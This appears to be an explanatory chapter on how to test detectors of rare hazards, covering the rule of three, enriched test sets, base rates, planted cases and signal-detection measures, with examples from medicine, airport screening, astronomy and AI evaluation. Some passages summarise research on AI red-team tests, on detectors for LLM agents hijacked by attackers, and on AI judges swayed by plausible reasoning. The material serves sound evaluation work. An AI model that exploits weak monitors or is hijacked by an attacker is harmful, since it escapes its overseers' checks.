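Suppose a detector misses a share m of all hazards. If the hazards are independent, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, a tester can rule out every m for which that chance is below 5 percent. The highest miss rate left is

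1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects in small medical trials. When n is above about 30, the result is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reported a series of operations with no complications.

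By this rule, if a detector catches all 300 real hazards in a test, we can conclude only that its miss rate is below about 1 percent. The table also shows how many ordinary cases it would take to find that many hazards.

| Hazards tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Ordinary cases needed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million |

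At 20 engine hubs a day, a workshop would need about 400 years to inspect three million. Someone would also have to determine the true condition of every hub, because checking only the hubs that raised alarms can never reveal a miss.

Even a good detector may fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 200 has only a 22 percent chance of catching 300 hazards in a row, and if it misses one, the test needs about 474 hazards to support the same 1 percent limit. High miss rates are much easier to establish. If a detector misses 56 of 100 hazards, its true miss rate is probably between 46 and 66 percent, which is precise enough to reject the detector for most purposes.

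*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models, where the rare event is a harmful answer. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test, its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is probably below 1 in 174. But a model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59 percent chance of getting through all 520 without a harmful answer. Many of the prompts are paraphrases of each other. If they come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 153 independent ones.

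Kaur adds that testers should run the same procedure on a model known to be capable of the harm, a check called a positive control. If the procedure cannot get a harmful answer even from that model, another model's perfect score is very weak evidence of safety. Kaur still sees some value in such tests, because for a harm that occurs in 1 answer in 100, about 300 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5 percent.

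A graph can hide the problem by showing a zero where there wasn't enough data. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment on how AI models respond when a tool occasionally fails. No failures occurred in any of the 90 sets of trials at the three lowest failure rates, which ranged from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000. Each set had at most 50 trials, so about 88 of the 90 would be expected to have no failures by chance alone. The zeros therefore aren't evidence of how the models respond to failures at those rates.

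### Test sets with extra hazards

Testers usually collect known hazards and mix them with harmless cases, making hazards much more common in the test than in real life. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. The hidden test set had 3,232 images with such changes and 23,176 without. The organisers expected about 1 image in 100 to show these changes in practice, so they scored each program 1,000 times, each time using all the images without changes and a new random sample of about 230 images with them.

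Several of the 11 teams' programs distinguished the two kinds of image well, but at thresholds that caught 90 percent of the cancerous changes, the share of alarms that were true remained low for most programs. For a program with a 90 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, moving from the proportions in the test set as collected to the realistic ratio would reduce the share of true alarms from 56 percent to 8 percent.

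The hit rate and false-alarm rate carry over from an enriched test set to real use, provided that hazards and harmless cases each look the same in both. The share of true alarms has to be recalculated for the real base rate, p:

share of alarms that are true = p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how large the error is when someone skips this step. On two sets of cases, in which real events made up 82 and 100 percent, an average of 95.5 percent of one detector's reports were correct. On a third set, where real events made up 10.5 percent, only 18.3 percent were correct, close to the 17.7 percent the formula had predicted.

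The base rate can change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-generated images and finds that their ranking reverses when 1 percent of images are AI-generated. At that rate, 57 percent of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13 percent of the other's, because the second detector's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

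A detector's measured false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases it is tested on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One of them flagged 12 percent of ordinary runs, 39 percent of harmless runs chosen to be difficult and 22 percent of runs in which an attack had failed, so its false-alarm rate in use would depend on how often each kind came up. It gave a hijacked run a higher score than a harmless one about 88 percent of the time, but with attacks in 2 percent of runs, it would still raise about 12 false alerts for each true one.

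The same paper recommends keeping every attack in the test and giving each less weight when adjusting results to a low base rate. An earlier version instead discarded attacks until they made up a realistic share of the test, which made the margin of error about 2.5 times as wide.

Weighting can't correct for hazards missing from the collection. A file of known engine cracks contains only the cracks that somebody found, so a test based on it will probably overstate the hit rate. Enriching the test set with hazards can also make human readers more willing to report one, as it may have done for the radiologists in the laboratory. It doesn't have this effect on a program with fixed weights that scores each image separately.

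### Planted cases

Planting hazards in ordinary work, such as fictitious weapons in airport X-ray images, keeps the surroundings realistic. After the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. The raters judged 34 percent of the images unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. The average hit rate at the airport was 88 percent. If screeners there had caught every unrealistic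 threat, their hit rate on the realistic ones would have been about 82 percent. That is a worst case, since an odd-looking threat is not always easy to find.

Planted cases can also change the performance they are meant to measure. In the letter searches by Becker and colleagues, adding extra targets did not make people better at finding a letter that never appeared among them. An airport's recorded hit rate could therefore rise while its screeners remained just as likely to miss a kind of weapon that the airport never planted. Varying the planted threats and reserving some kinds for occasional tests would both help.

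### The same object in two places

A low hit rate for pedestrians on motorways could mean that a classifier has a low prior for them there, or just that they tend to be further away and harder to see. A tester can separate these explanations with matched pairs, by putting the same pedestrian into a street scene and a motorway scene, at the same size and contrast, and comparing the scores. Any difference then comes from the surroundings.

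Pairs are also efficient. Suppose a detector catches the pedestrian only in the street version in 30 of 200 pairs, only in the motorway version in 5, and in both or neither in the rest. If location made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 45,000 experiments.

Pedestrians are rarer on motorways, so a difference between the scores can be correct. In the earlier example, the log-odds of a pedestrian fell by about 8.6 between the street and the motorway, as the training frequencies justified. Near a crash, where 1 image in 100 contained a pedestrian, the log-odds should have been only about 1.7 lower than on the street. The pairs measure how strongly the place affects the score, but the tester needs real base rates to judge whether the effect is too strong.

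The object must also look equally natural in both places, which is difficult. In the airport study, screeners found something unrealistic in 65 percent of the images with a threat projected among loose items in a tray, but in only 8 percent of the images with a threat projected into a bag. A tester should also score both scenes without the object, because a cluttered background can raise the score by itself.

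### Estimating d′ and the threshold

With hazards and harmless cases for each setting, a tester can find out whether the setting changed the threshold or made the hazards harder to distinguish. The tester runs the model on both kinds of case, counts the alarms and calculates d′ from the two rates with the formula given earlier. The same rates also give the threshold:

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

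This version of the threshold is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so a positive value means that the model is biased against raising an alarm. A rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent has no finite z-score. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of alarms and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 14 AI models that judge whether an answer about an image is correct. Only the explanation attached to the answer changed. If a wrong answer is the hazard and rejecting it is the alarm, then without an explanation the average hit rate was 42.4 percent and the average false-alarm rate was 23.3 percent. With step-by-step reasoning supporting the answer, the rates fell to 28.6 and 11.7 percent.

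Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d′ of 0.54 without the reasoning and 0.63 with it, while the threshold rises from 0.46 to 0.88. Cai and colleagues calculated the values for each model separately and also found that only the threshold changed reliably. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points because the models rejected fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. A test that reported only accuracy would have hidden almost all of the change.

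When a model gives graded scores, a tester can also check the formulas' assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. The tester measures the hit rate and false-alarm rate at several thresholds, then plots z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). Equal widths produce a line with a slope of 1. If the hazard curve is twice as wide as the harmless one, the slope is one half, and a single value of d′ no longer describes the model.

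### A telescope detector and unfamiliar signals

Astronomers who search for radio signals from other civilisations face an extreme version of the problem, since they have no confirmed example of such a signal. Imran (2026), in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, trained a neural network on artificial signals in recordings from the Breakthrough Listen search, then froze its weights for every test. Imran set the network's threshold so that 1 percent of 10,800 recordings without a signal would raise a false alarm. At that threshold, it caught 663 of 1,200 signals of the kind it was trained on, or 55 percent.

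The formula gives a d′ of about 2.5 for those two rates. But the network scored a recording with a signal higher than one without in about 85 percent of comparisons, which corresponds to a d′ of only 1.5 if the curves are equally wide. The figures are consistent if the signal curve is more than twice as wide as the other. Some signals were evidently very easy for the network to detect and others almost impossible.

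Imran then added 15,000 artificial signals and pieces of interference to real recordings from the Green Bank telescope, using ten shapes and five levels of brightness, measured relative to the typical strength of the background noise. The table gives the share of each shape that the network flagged at two of those levels.

| Planted shape | Half as bright as the noise | Four times as bright |
|---|---|---|
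| Steep straight line | 41% | 2% |
| Curved line | 53% | 2% |
| S-shaped line | not the peak | 90% |
| Pulsed line | about 1% | about 1% |
| Dispersed burst | about 1% | about 1% |
| Interference resembling a signal | 63% | 2% |

The network's hit rate for S-shaped lines rose with brightness, from 25 percent at the faintest level to the 90 percent in the table. For pulsed lines and dispersed bursts, it stayed close to the false-alarm rate at every brightness. An average over the five signal shapes would therefore describe none of them well. Imran had assumed, without checking, that these shapes were absent from the training data, so the network may have detected the S-shaped lines well because they resembled something it had already seen.

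Brighter signals, even familiar ones, were often harder to detect. The hit rate for a line like those in the training data fell from 59 to 9 percent between the same two levels. Imran could not explain this. The network may have learned to treat brightness as a sign of interference, or the planted signals may have differed from the training signals in how the recordings were rescaled.

Each planted signal had a matched recording without it, which helps show why signals were missed. At the brightest level, adding a steep line raised the score in 94 percent of pairs, but the score crossed the threshold in only 2 percent. The network responded to most of these lines but gave them too little weight. Pulsed lines and dispersed bursts barely changed the score, so lowering the threshold would add false alarms without helping to find these signals.

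Imran also used planted signals to test a filter that compared recordings made with the telescope pointing at the star and away from it, since interference from Earth should appear in both. The filter cut the false alarm rate on the signal-like interference from 63 percent to under 1 percent, but it kept only 25 of 1,775 correct detections. Testing on interference alone would have missed this loss. The results come from a single training run and concern unfamiliar shapes more than learned rarity, but this method of testing would work for any detector if testers can insert realistic hazards into its input.

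### Right once or right every time

A miss rate of 3 percent can mean that a model always misses the same 3 percent of hazards, or that it misses any hazard 3 percent of the time. Running the model again helps only if the second is true. To tell which is true, testers have to repeat each test and vary it slightly.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the five averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

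Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The five models could answer the questions in every group when they had several tries, so their failures came mostly from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability. That would be a reason for a monitor to check the same input again. But 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

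These percentages are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This makes the exam an enriched test set, but it is enriched with questions that models have failed rather than with hazards. Repeated tries also don't count as new hazards under the rule of three, so ten correct answers about each of 30 hazards are evidence about 30 hazards, not 300.

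### Hazards nobody has imagined

All these tests depend on somebody choosing the hazards. Suppose a detector catches all 300 hazards in a test but misses every hazard of a kind the test leaves out. If that kind makes up 5 percent of real hazards, the detector's true miss rate is at least 5 percent, five times the limit from the rule of three. If nobody knows how common the omitted kind is, the test sets no upper limit on the overall miss rate. Kaur likewise argues that an AI model's perfect score on one set of prompts puts no limit on harm in use unless there is some reason to think the prompts resemble actual use. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which found no false detections among 20 components of a system, also states that its 13.9 percent upper limit does not cover unseen kinds of component.

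Checking a random sample of real cases removes the need to choose the hazards in advance. But if a hazard occurs once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no examples of it. The person checking also has to recognise the hazard when it appears, and Volvo's inspectors did not.

Testers can also withhold a known kind of hazard from training and see whether the detector still finds it, as the weather researchers did with strong storms. If the detector fails, it handles at least one kind of novelty badly. Success is encouraging, but this test can only use hazards that somebody already knows about.
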